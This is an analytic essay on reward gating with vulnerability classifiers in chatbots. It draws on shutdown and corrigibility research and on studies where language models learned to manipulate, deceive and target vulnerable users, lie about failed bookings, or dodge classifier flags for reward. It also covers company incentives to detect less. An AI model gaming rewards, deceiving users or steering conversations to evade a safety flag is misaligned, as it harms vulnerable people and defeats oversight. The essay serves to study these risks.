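If the model receives a reward of 7 when the classifier flags a user, it gains nothing by avoiding the flag. Raising the reward to 9 gives it an incentive to provoke a flag, for example by pressing a cheerful user to talk about the worst day of their life.

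The right award also depends on when the flag comes, and is $10-t$ points after turn $t$. If the operator always gave 7 points, a model that delayed the flag until turn nine would earn 16 points in total. The award must not depend on what happens after the flag. If the operator gave 1 point for each further turn, it would again be rewarding the model for keeping a distressed user in the chat.

Real conversations have no fixed length, so the operator has to estimate how long each would have lasted. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies an easy mistake here: awarding the model what it could expect to earn once it is already in the situation that triggers the switch. Suppose users who have just described a bereavement tend to leave after four more turns. If the operator awards 4 points, the model earns 7 by inviting the user to talk and still earns 10 by changing the subject.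 The operator has to award what the model would have earned by avoiding the flag.

### The same problem in research on shutdown

Researchers studying how to turn off AI systems worked on this problem years earlier. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed adjusting a system's goals so that it values both outcomes of an event equally, and so gains nothing by influencing which one happens. Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls the general task the "switch problem", in which pressing a button changes the system's goal and the system should neither prevent nor cause the press.

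Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, work through the case of a shutdown button. They prove that if the payoff for shutting down is too low, the system will accept some cost to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the system will accept some cost to get them to press it. To balance the two, they add a correction to the payoff after a press:

$$\text{correction} = \mathbb{E}[\text{normal payoff} \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{shutdown payoff} \mid \text{press}]$$

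In the chatbot example, this is $10-3=7$.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) includes an example close to an age gate. A robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for asking to see ID. It loses another if a person checks the guest's ID and finds a mistake, which can happen to only 1% of guests. Half the guests are adults, and the robot can guess from looks who is an adult with two-thirds accuracy. It earns about 0.5 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody.

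A correction like the one above cancels what the robot would gain from the extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe basing the reward on something the robot can't influence, such as whether the guest would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. A chatbot's operator could similarly let only the user's first message, written before the model has replied, decide whether the engagement reward counts. The model would then have no reason to steer the conversation, but the gate would miss vulnerable users who start with small talk. An age gate based on a verified birth date avoids the problem because nothing the model writes can change the date.

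These methods remove the motive to avoid the flag but don't give the model a reason to help the classifier. Soares and colleagues prove that a system with their correction won't give up even the smallest amount of utility to keep its shutdown mechanism working. *Human Control* (2023) similarly notes that such systems don't prepare for the possibility of a shutdown instruction. If changing the subject earns a tenth of a point more than inviting the user to talk, a compensating reward of 7 points won't stop the model from changing the subject, so the reward for helpfulness has to.

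Soares and colleagues are skeptical of penalties, a more obvious remedy for evasive replies, because they give a system a reason to look for behavior that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. For example, a model penalized for changing the subject might stay on it but reply so flatly that the user gives up.

The parallel with shutdown has limits. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown in catastrophic situations needs substantial extra assumptions. A prominent theorem by Elliott Thornley shows that a system will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. But the theorem assumes, among other things, that the system doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, and some natural responses reject that assumption.

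This objection matters less for a gated reward, because a chatbot can learn to work around the switch without planning ahead or wanting to keep running. Training only has to reinforce the replies that earned more. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) illustrate the incentive in *AI Safety Gridworlds* with a small grid in which an agent must cross a square that stops it half the time. The agent earns more by first making a detour to a button that disables the interruption. They note that policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, are not "safely interruptible" unless modified, so interruptions can affect what the agent learns to do. They also point out that a reward of zero can attract a system as well as repel it. If a difficult conversation would have earned the chatbot negative points, provoking the flag would raise its score to zero.

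### Deleting flagged conversations

An operator could instead leave flagged conversations out of the training data, but would have to delete each one entirely. If a conversation were only cut off at the flag, the model would still earn only 3 points for the part that remained. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) makes the same point about robots, which can still learn to avoid the button because ending a trial early limits their total reward.

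Many training methods compare each conversation's reward with the average. A deleted conversation then pushes the model in neither direction, so inviting a user to talk no longer counts against it. But the training now aims to maximize the average reward among unflagged conversations,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid f=0\,]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $f=0$ means no flag. Changing the subject with a distressed user still gains ground if it earns more than that average.

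Soares and colleagues found a stranger problem with objectives that count only the cases where the button isn't pressed. In their example, a system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It can raise its average to 10 by building a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. They call this "managing the news". A chatbot could do the same with users who are about to leave. If it earns one point per turn, and half of users stay for ten turns and half for two, the average is 6 points. Getting the second group flagged would remove their conversations from the average and raise it to 10. A model might never discover this trick, but if it did, the operator would see more false alarms among the users least interested in the chatbot.

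More seriously, deleting flagged conversations leaves the ones the classifier missed in the training data. In the made-up product with 200 vulnerable users, deletion removes 160 conversations and leaves 40. If pressuring vulnerable people keeps them in the chat, the model can learn to pressure them from those 40. It also loses the 160 conversations that might have taught it to treat distressed people well. The 40 missed users probably express their trouble indirectly, so the model would be learning to exploit the users the gate is least able to protect.

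They make up only about 0.4% of the unflagged users, which may sound too few to teach a model anything.

### Models that learned to target 2% of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model can learn to exploit a small minority. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and trained it to please users simulated by another language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these conversations, then had it hold new ones and trained it again.

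The experiment had four settings and about 128,000 opening situations. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as gambling or theft, and liked being encouraged. In another, the chatbot tried to book a flight or hotel, the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. In the third, users asked for advice on a risky choice, and in the fourth, they raised a political question.

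At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behavior. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to play down the risks of harmful choices and to agree with extreme political opinions. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behavior too.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior, and the background notes the model saw implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

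The notes made these users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other versions in which half of the users were exploitable:

- When the only difference was a favorite color, the model learned to target people who liked red, such as an athlete who insisted on red cleats. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible people.
- When the notes were gone and the users' messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed easily after two.
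- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to find out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

In the last version, the model had in effect become a vulnerability classifier, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80%, and used the result to select whom to harm. The color version is more worrying for the switch because a classifier that looks for signs of distress has no basis for flagging someone who likes red. A model may therefore find exploitable people through clues that the operator's classifier ignores.

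The study did not include a gate. If an operator withheld the reward for flagged users and its classifier caught 80% of the exploitable users, the exploitable users' share of the remaining feedback would fall from 2% to about 0.4%, much as in the made-up product. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting weakened as the exploitable group shrank, but they don't describe results for a group that small.

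Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The model's scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no different after training in which 2% of users were exploitable.

### Filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was mixing safety examples into the training data, which did little even when they made up as much as 75% of it. In the therapy setting, this improved the model's scores on the standard tests without much reducing the harm, which could give a developer false confidence.

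The other remedy was to have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones from training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the remaining harm was sometimes harder to see. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of making them, for instance by questioning the weather at their destination. The judge could see the failed bookings, and the researchers had told it that hiding errors was deceptive.

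A hypothetical example shows how a filter can have this effect. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful conversations are blatant and 20 are subtle, and the judge catches 95% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The filter lets through 4 blatant conversations and 16 subtle ones. It has removed 80% of the harmful conversations, but subtle manipulation has grown from 20% of the harmful examples to 80%.

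In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that the judge accepted. A more accurate judge would help, but might not be enough if training keeps rewarding behavior that the judge only just accepts.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers concede that parts of it were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. The conversations were only one or two turns long. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short versions. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to target a few exploitable people, but weaker evidence that it would learn to change the subject in turn two to earn reward in turn ten, though better training methods could make it able to learn this.

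Developers have also trained models on the reactions of real users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a 2025 method that learns to predict which replies users of a live product will react to positively. RLUF improved results in live use but also created pressure toward *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended. The 2026 paper's method instead predicts several kinds of user behavior over different periods. If the model starts to exploit one of them, developers can make that behavior lower the model's score. This could also help with a gated reward, if someone notices the problem and the harmed users behave differently enough to show up in the data.

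### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

A model can exploit vulnerable people even if nobody has trained it to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants and collected 619,600 replies. They wrote 540 everyday scenarios, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one scenario, an airline passenger who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's tight finances as the reason.

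To separate exploitation from ordinary selling, the researchers paired each disclosure with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then measured how much more often the assistant used the customer's situation as a reason to choose the promoted option:

$$\text{targeting} = (\text{rise for vulnerable customers}) - (\text{rise for the matched controls})$$

Each rise is the change in the share of exploitative replies when the assistant receives the goal.

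Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option, and 12 exploited disclosed distress or financial strain to do so. Among the nine open-source models, targeting averaged 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for financial strain. These averages rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions promised the assistant 100 points for each successful sale. But customers with nobody to ask for advice were no more likely to be exploited than the controls, and customers who said they didn't understand the subject were slightly less likely.

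Two GPT models showed no significant positive targeting. GPT-6.1-sol rarely pushed the operator's option. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies when openly told to, but its targeting of financial strain was −6.7 points. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. This suggests that a developer can build the protection into the model itself, without a separate classifier to decide who is vulnerable.

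Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to tell exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones. On test sets with equal numbers of each, the best detector was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it could also read the customer's message. Language models without special training averaged at most 62%, when guessing would score 50%. These detectors judge the assistant's conduct and not the customer's state, but they missed more exploitative pushes when the customer was vulnerable:

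| Customer's situation | Missed, open-source models (control) | Missed, closed-source models (control) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | 19.2% (15.8%) | 17.6% (8.0%) |
| Financial strain | 28.6% (10.4%) | 30.4% (3.3%) |
| Little knowledge | 28.5% (15.7%) | 27.6% (9.5%) |
| Nobody to ask | 15.0% (8.1%) | 13.7% (8.8%) |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that sympathy may hide the exploitation, because a comforting sentence and a manipulative one can both begin by mentioning that money is tight.

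This pattern would be a problem if a developer used such a detector to clean its training data. Suppose the data contained 100 exploitative pushes aimed at people short of money and 100 aimed at people who said money was no issue. At the miss rates for open-source models, the filter would miss about 29 of the first group and 10 of the second. It would remove most of the exploitation, but most of what remained would target people short of money.

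Detectors also did worse on vulnerabilities that were missing from their training. When the researchers left one of the four situations out of training and tested on it, detectors ranked an exploitative push above an ordinary one 73% of the time, down from 84%. A detector trained on money worries and distress might therefore be poor at detecting exploitation of grief, a situation the study did not include.

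Even a perfect detector would not show who is responsible. When the assistant was instructed to hide its goal, the standard detectors could still recognize the exploitation, but they did little better than guessing when judging whether a push came from an operator's goal. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data helped considerably.

All the results come from single replies to invented customers in English, with two options and a goal that always contradicted the model's own recommendation. Real support chats are longer, and a customer can push back or ask someone else. The study measured what assistants wrote, not what customers did. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment with real people in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, while participants still rated the advisers as helpful. But they also cite a study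 of more than 10,000 people that found a model's tendency to manipulate doesn't reliably predict how well the manipulation works.

The test's biggest limitation as evidence about a gated reward is that the customer always disclosed the problem in the first message. The assistant had no chance to prevent the disclosure, so the test can't detect the behavior in the worked example. The goal also came from an instruction rather than from training.

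A more direct test would train two copies of a model on long conversations, one with an engagement reward gated by the classifier and one with no engagement reward. Both would then talk to the same 1,000 simulated users, all written as recently bereaved but slow to say so. If 800 users told the second copy about their loss and only 500 told the first, the first copy would have learned from the gate to avoid the subject. The testers would have to count the disclosures themselves, because the classifier used in training would show only that the first copy had fewer grieving users.

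## Why the company running the classifier may prefer to detect less

The company running the classifier has a financial motive to flag fewer users, because each flag switches off goals that earn it money. A model in training can have a similar motive and learn to avoid flags that reduce its reward. The company can avoid them much more easily, because it sets the classifier's threshold.

With the earlier costs of one cent for a lost ad and $5 for a miss, the gate should remove ads for anyone whose chance of being vulnerable exceeds about 0.2%. But the user bears most of that $5. Suppose only $0.25 of it comes back to the operator, through complaints, lost customers and the occasional lawsuit. The best threshold for the operator is then

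$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.25} \approx 3.8\%$$

which is about 19 times as high. Here is how that could work out among a million users, if the classifier's scores match real frequencies:

| Chance of being vulnerable | Users | Vulnerable users among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1.5% | 40,000 | 600 |
| About 0.03% | 959,000 | 300 |

Both thresholds flag the top group and not the bottom group, so they differ only on the middle group. Flagging the middle group would cost the operator $394 in needlessly lost ads and save it $150. The operator therefore saves $244 by leaving the ads on, which lowers the gate's sensitivity from 80% to 40%. The 600 vulnerable people in that group suffer $2,850 of harm as a result.

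A team that tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best results for revenue and complaints will end up near 3.8%, even if nobody at the company wants this and the team never discusses vulnerable users.

### What pulls the other way

The $0.25 figure is invented and may be far too low. If one miss in 100,000 turned into a scandal that cost the company $1 million, that would add $10 to the expected cost of every miss. The operator's best threshold would then fall to about 0.1%, below society's. Lost trust can also raise the cost of a miss. At one cent an ad, a customer who cancels an $8 monthly subscription costs the company as much as 800 lost ads a month.

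Employees can also push back, and some leave in protest, as Zoë Hitzig did when OpenAI began testing ads.

These pressures are uneven, though. A teenager's death makes the news and may end in court. A widow who takes out a bad loan after seeing an ad will probably blame herself or the lender, and she can't know that a classifier should have removed the ad. So fear of scandal should make companies careful about suicide and children, but much less careful about debt, grief and loneliness.

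### Meta's threshold for scam advertisers

The best-documented example of an operator's threshold concerns advertisers, not users. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents (the story is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. It banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud.

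By the cost rule, a 95% threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. A ban can ruin a small business, so a high threshold is partly defensible. Meta's treatment of suspected scammers who fell below the threshold is harder to defend. It charged them more in its ad auctions, so they won fewer auctions but paid more for the ones they won. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to reduce scam ads, and that in tests scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly.

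According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Other documents compared expected fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from just the scam ads with the highest legal risk. As in the example with $0.25 and $5, the company expected to pay for only part of the harm.

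Stone called the documents a selective view of Meta's approach. He said that the 10% estimate included many legitimate ads and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta's experience in China suggests that technology wasn't the main limit on reducing banned ads. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and denied that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had ordered its closure.

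Staff pressure had limited effect too. One employee began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Colleagues praised it, but Reuters checked five of the accounts named in the reports and found two still live more than six months later.

### Detecting less without lying

An operator can keep the number of people a classifier flags low, while still appearing honest, by setting a high threshold or by defining the problem narrowly. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' text, when police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier trained to enforce those rules could be perfect by the company's own measure and still miss about three quarters of the scams the police reported.

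The company can also avoid counting the vulnerable users its classifier misses. A proper count is expensive, and the result could embarrass the company or help someone sue it. User complaints are a cheaper source of evidence, but they help only if someone reads them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

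Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month, had a similar experience with OpenAI. Adler recounts that Brooks wrote to the company's support team about severe psychological harm and offered his transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and, when he protested, sent a general message about chatbots making mistakes. Adler sympathizes with the support team, which handles an enormous number of questions and isn't trained for crises, but Brooks was offering OpenAI a detailed account of a case it had missed, for free.

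Finally, an operator can raise flags and do nothing with them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that no flag ended a conversation or alerted his parents. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the allegation is true, a lower threshold would have made no difference, because the flags had so little effect.

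Adler's finding about the flags on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks is weaker evidence of inaction, because OpenAI may not have seen any flags at the time. OpenAI did confirm to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether the company's systems have flagged a conversation.

In one respect, ignoring a flag is worse for the company than never raising it, because the flag leaves a record that a plaintiff could find. The company could reduce this risk by acting on its flags or by raising fewer of them.

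### Laws that reward not knowing

Some laws encourage the second response. The main US law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children, and to other services only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A general-purpose service has no duty to investigate its users' ages. If it never asks for or estimates them, it has fewer users it must treat as children, while a competitor with an age classifier may take on new obligations with every flag. It's unclear whether a 70% estimate counts as actual knowledge, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against producing one.

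The EU's rule on ads to minors, which applies only when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, has the same weakness. So does the part of California's SB 243 that covers users the operator knows are minors.

A company may still build an age classifier for other reasons. OpenAI built one, and its reasons included lawsuits, criticism over teenagers' safety, and the wish to offer adults more freedom.

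The obvious fix is to hold companies responsible for what they should have known. In 2024 the US Senate passed a bill that would have added knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" to the children's privacy law, but it did not become law that year. Such a standard makes it riskier for companies to avoid finding out, but it also gives them a reason to examine every user more closely, which critics of classification want to prevent.

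British gambling regulation offers a compromise. According to the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), companies don't have to screen every customer for bereavement, illness and other causes of vulnerability, but they must act on the information they have. They must also monitor customers' gambling from the moment an account is opened, so they may not know about a divorce but should notice heavy losses at four in the morning.

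A similar rule for chatbots could treat an operator as knowing whatever its ad system used to choose an ad. If the system can use an eviction notice to choose a loan offer, the operator could hardly argue that it didn't know about the eviction. The rule would require no extra surveillance, and an operator that didn't want the responsibility could stop using conversations to target ads.

### The gambling industry's longer record

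A British gambling rule, in force since February 2023, is the closest precedent for switching off commercial goals when a classifier flags a vulnerable user. When an online gambling company finds "strong indicators of harm" for a customer, it must stop direct and targeted marketing to them and prevent them from taking up new bonuses, such as free bets. The rule also requires automated action, and customers can contest automated decisions.

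Companies must look at seven kinds of evidence: how much customers spend, their spending patterns, how long they spend gambling, their gambling behavior (such as chasing losses), what they tell the company, how they use tools such as deposit limits, and account details such as failed deposits. But each company decides for itself which indicators are strong. According to the guidance, companies have often set deposit or loss thresholds far too high compared with what most people can afford.

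The incentive to detect less is much stronger in gambling than in advertising. NatCen's *Patterns of Play* (2022) analyzed about 139,000 accounts from seven companies between July 2018 and June 2019. The 1% of online bettors who staked the most provided 36.4% of the companies' winnings from betting, and the top 10% provided 79.1%. On average, a customer in the top 1% was worth about 57 times as much as one outside it. Not all of them gamble harmfully, but they are the customers most likely to cross a spending threshold, and a company that flags one may lose thousands of pounds. SBC News' *GambleAware raises concerns of gambling prevalence in UK's most deprived areas* (2022) reports that the research led to a recommendation that companies consider lowering their threshold for contacting customers.

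Companion apps may resemble betting more than ChatGPT's ads do, because the users who depend most on a companion may also pay the most. If they do, a correct flag loses the operator even more revenue than a false alarm.

These examples of what goes wrong come from the Gambling Commission's enforcement cases, as described in its *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026), on Betfred's online business; its *Paddy Power Betfair Public Statement* (2025); and a collection of its statements (2026). The payments by NetBet and Octopus Game were also for failures to guard against money laundering.

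| Company | Payment | One of the failings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NetBet (November 2025) | £650,000 | Its policy didn't show how it would stop marketing and new bonuses for customers with strong indicators of harm |
| Paddy Power and Betfair (December 2025) | £2 million | A customer deposited £25,000 in 25 days before the company identified and contacted them |
| Octopus Game (March 2026) | £26,000 | It received reports on customers at risk but didn't contact them promptly |
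| Betfred (June 2026) | £900,000 | It never clearly defined its strong indicators of harm |

Betfred's case shows how much harm a missing definition and a slow process can do. After its system flagged an account for a safer-gambling review, it would not flag that account again for seven days. One customer passed a deposit limit that triggered a check. Betfred contacted the customer and took no further action, and the customer then deposited and lost another £17,900 within 24 hours. Betfred's £900,000 payment equals about 50 such losses.

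The regulator found that systems at Paddy Power and Betfair were "not sensitive enough" to detect some signs of harm, such as overnight play. Their alerts nearly always came the day after the gambling session. A spokesperson for their owner, Flutter, told SBC News (2025) that there was no suggestion any of the customers in question had come to harm, and that the vast majority of its checks now happen in real time.

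These cases show that a legal duty to run a gate doesn't ensure that the gate works, even in an industry with a dedicated regulator. They don't prove that the companies chose to detect less, because poor software or understaffing would look much the same. All the errors favored the companies, but this is unsurprising because the regulator was looking for customers they had failed to protect, not customers they had restricted too readily.

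The British rules guard against thresholds that are too high. Each year, a company must contact or otherwise intervene with a share of its customers at least as large as the rate of problem gambling for the products it offers. If the surveyed rate is 2% and the company intervenes with only 0.5% of its customers, its threshold is almost certainly too high. Regulators could make the same comparison for chatbots, without reading conversations, wherever surveys give a reasonable base rate.

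However, the safeguard covers only the number of interactions. A company with 10,000 customers, 200 of them problem gamblers, could meet the 2% minimum by emailing 200 customers at random, about four of whom would be problem gamblers. The rule also doesn't set out what the interactions must achieve. Online companies reported 5.2 million interactions in the first quarter of 2026, 32% more than a year earlier, according to the Gambling Commission. Most were automated, and direct interactions fell by 9%. The regulator attributes the increase in automated contact to companies refining their algorithms. They may be finding more people at risk, but they may also be sending more messages that people ignore.

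### How OpenAI's ad policy has changed

A company can also change what its gate covers. OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its ad policy, which makes it possible to follow the changes made in 2026:

| Month | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| March | First published version |
| April | Medical, legal and financial advice are no longer blocked by default |
| May | New section on how OpenAI reviews ads |
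| July | Clearer list of eligible health and financial ads, and new rules for advertisers |
| August | Legal services permitted in the US, and clearer rules on job and housing ads |
| September | Clearer statement of OpenAI's right to decline ads, including for business reasons |
| November | More detail on the existing placement rules |

In April OpenAI opened up conversations about health, money and law to ads, and over the summer it clarified or extended the list of advertisers who would most like to appear in them. That order may make some readers suspicious. Defense lawyers most want to reach someone who was arrested last night, but that person is also in the "urgent legal jeopardy" that is supposed to keep ads away. Ads in these conversations may also be worth more. If an advertiser pays $5 a click and one user in 100 clicks, showing the ad earns 5 cents instead of one. With the other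 costs unchanged, the operator's best threshold rises from 3.8% to about 17%.

Another, more innocent explanation is that blocking a whole subject also keeps useful ads from people who aren't in any trouble, as the argument from proportion suggests. OpenAI approves health and financial advertisers case by case and has kept sensitive conversations off limits to ads throughout. A company that only wanted revenue would probably not have listed grief, loneliness and housing instability as reasons to show no ads.

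The log doesn't show which reading is right, because the same changes would appear under either. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many sensitive conversations included ads before and after April, but the policy doesn't give that figure. Under the policy, OpenAI uses monitoring and user reports to find ads that break its rules, but a grieving user who sees an ordinary furniture ad has no particular reason to report it.

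The April change also made the policy harder to check. Outsiders can easily test a rule against ads in conversations about medical advice, but testing whether a system can recognize a "sensitive health condition" takes far more work. The November examples give testers something specific to try, but OpenAI describes them as a clarification, so the classifier may not have changed.

### Whether a gate makes room for riskier products

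A better classifier doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because the company may respond by offering every unflagged user something more dangerous. In the made-up product with 200 vulnerable users, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% cuts the misses from 40 to 20. If the company then introduces a feature that does three times as much harm to each missed user, total harm rises by half.

The clearest example is ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which would offer erotica to verified adults. Altman said new safety tools had made it possible. Tangermann, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, writes that Altman's announcement surprised many staff and executives. People at OpenAI worried about the minors whom age prediction was missing, and also about compulsive use and emotional attachment, which an age check does not prevent in adults.

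OpenAI also planned some limits for everyone. The erotic chats would be text only, and ChatGPT would encourage users to look for relationships in the real world. After postponing the launch in March 2026, the company told the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

The delay suggests that a poor classifier can hold a product back, at least when the possible scandal involves children and sex. Gates don't always encourage recklessness. Other companies have released sexual chatbots with weak checks or none, and adults who want such a product gain something from it. But if OpenAI would not have allowed erotica on ChatGPT without age prediction, every minor the system missed after a launch would be worse off because of the gate.

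### Changing the incentive

**Published miss rates** would let users and regulators compare companies, but only if outsiders define a miss. In the example with a million users, the company's preferred threshold misses 900 of the 1,500 vulnerable people, or 60%. If the company counted only the 700 who openly described their trouble, and all 600 of its correct flags were among them, it could report a miss rate of 14% without changing the classifier or reporting anything false. Publication would work better if outsiders also drew the sample.

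**Outside audits** avoid some of this. The Gambling Commission could reconstruct what happened to individual customers because it had access to the companies' records, which testers with ordinary accounts don't have. But its audits are slow to have an effect. It assessed Betfred in May and June 2024 and published its findings two years later. The Commission says Betfred failed to define strong indicators of harm until December 2025, a year and a half after the assessment. A chatbot company might replace its classifier several times in that period, so auditors would need to repeat a short test often.

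**Thresholds set by others** take away the operator's easiest way to detect less, which is to raise the threshold. The British regulator is moving in this direction for gamblers in financial difficulty. Under the plan in the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), the largest companies will have to request a check when a customer's net deposits exceed £5,000 in 24 hours, or £2,500 for high-risk groups such as people under 25. Credit reference agencies, not the gambling companies, will supply the assessment. The limits will eventually fall to £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, with lower limits for people under 25.

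The plan makes flags harder to avoid by taking the threshold and much of the detection away from the company, which profits when a vulnerable user goes undetected. Its weakness is that, in the early stages, the regulator won't punish a company just for failing to act on an assessment. The company's other duties still apply, but for now it has some room to ignore a flag.

It would also be harder to copy for chatbots, because a score of 0.6 may mean different things from different companies' classifiers, whereas £5,000 is the same amount at every gambling company. A regulator could instead require companies to treat doubtful cases as flagged, as OpenAI already does for age. Or it could set a maximum miss rate on a shared set of test conversations, kept secret so that companies can't train on them.

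**Liability** directly changes the operator's incentive. If the operator had to pay the full $5 for each miss, its best threshold would match society's. In the million-user example, it would start flagging the middle group if it had to pay even about 66 cents of each $5, or 13% of the harm.

Few people harmed by an ad will sue. If one in 20 wins compensation, the operator pays an average of 25 cents per miss, the figure used to calculate the 3.8% threshold. A court could award 20 times the harm to make up for the cases that never reach it. But a person who took out a bad loan would still have to show that the ad caused it and that the operator should have removed the ad. For small harms spread across many people, fines based on a measured miss rate seem more practical than lawsuits.

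The trigger for liability matters as much as the amount. If a company pays only when it flagged someone and then failed to act, it can save money by flagging fewer people. It should be liable for foreseeable harm whether or not its classifier flagged the user. A good record of looking for users the classifier missed should count in the company's favor, because otherwise the companies that search hardest will have the most evidence against them.

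In September 2026, the House of Lords Liaison Committee called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising in Great Britain (Dawson, 2026, *House of Lords committee calls for comprehensive ban on gambling ads*). A ban would still need enforcement, but its effect would not depend on how hard a gambling company tried to identify the customers it should stop advertising to.
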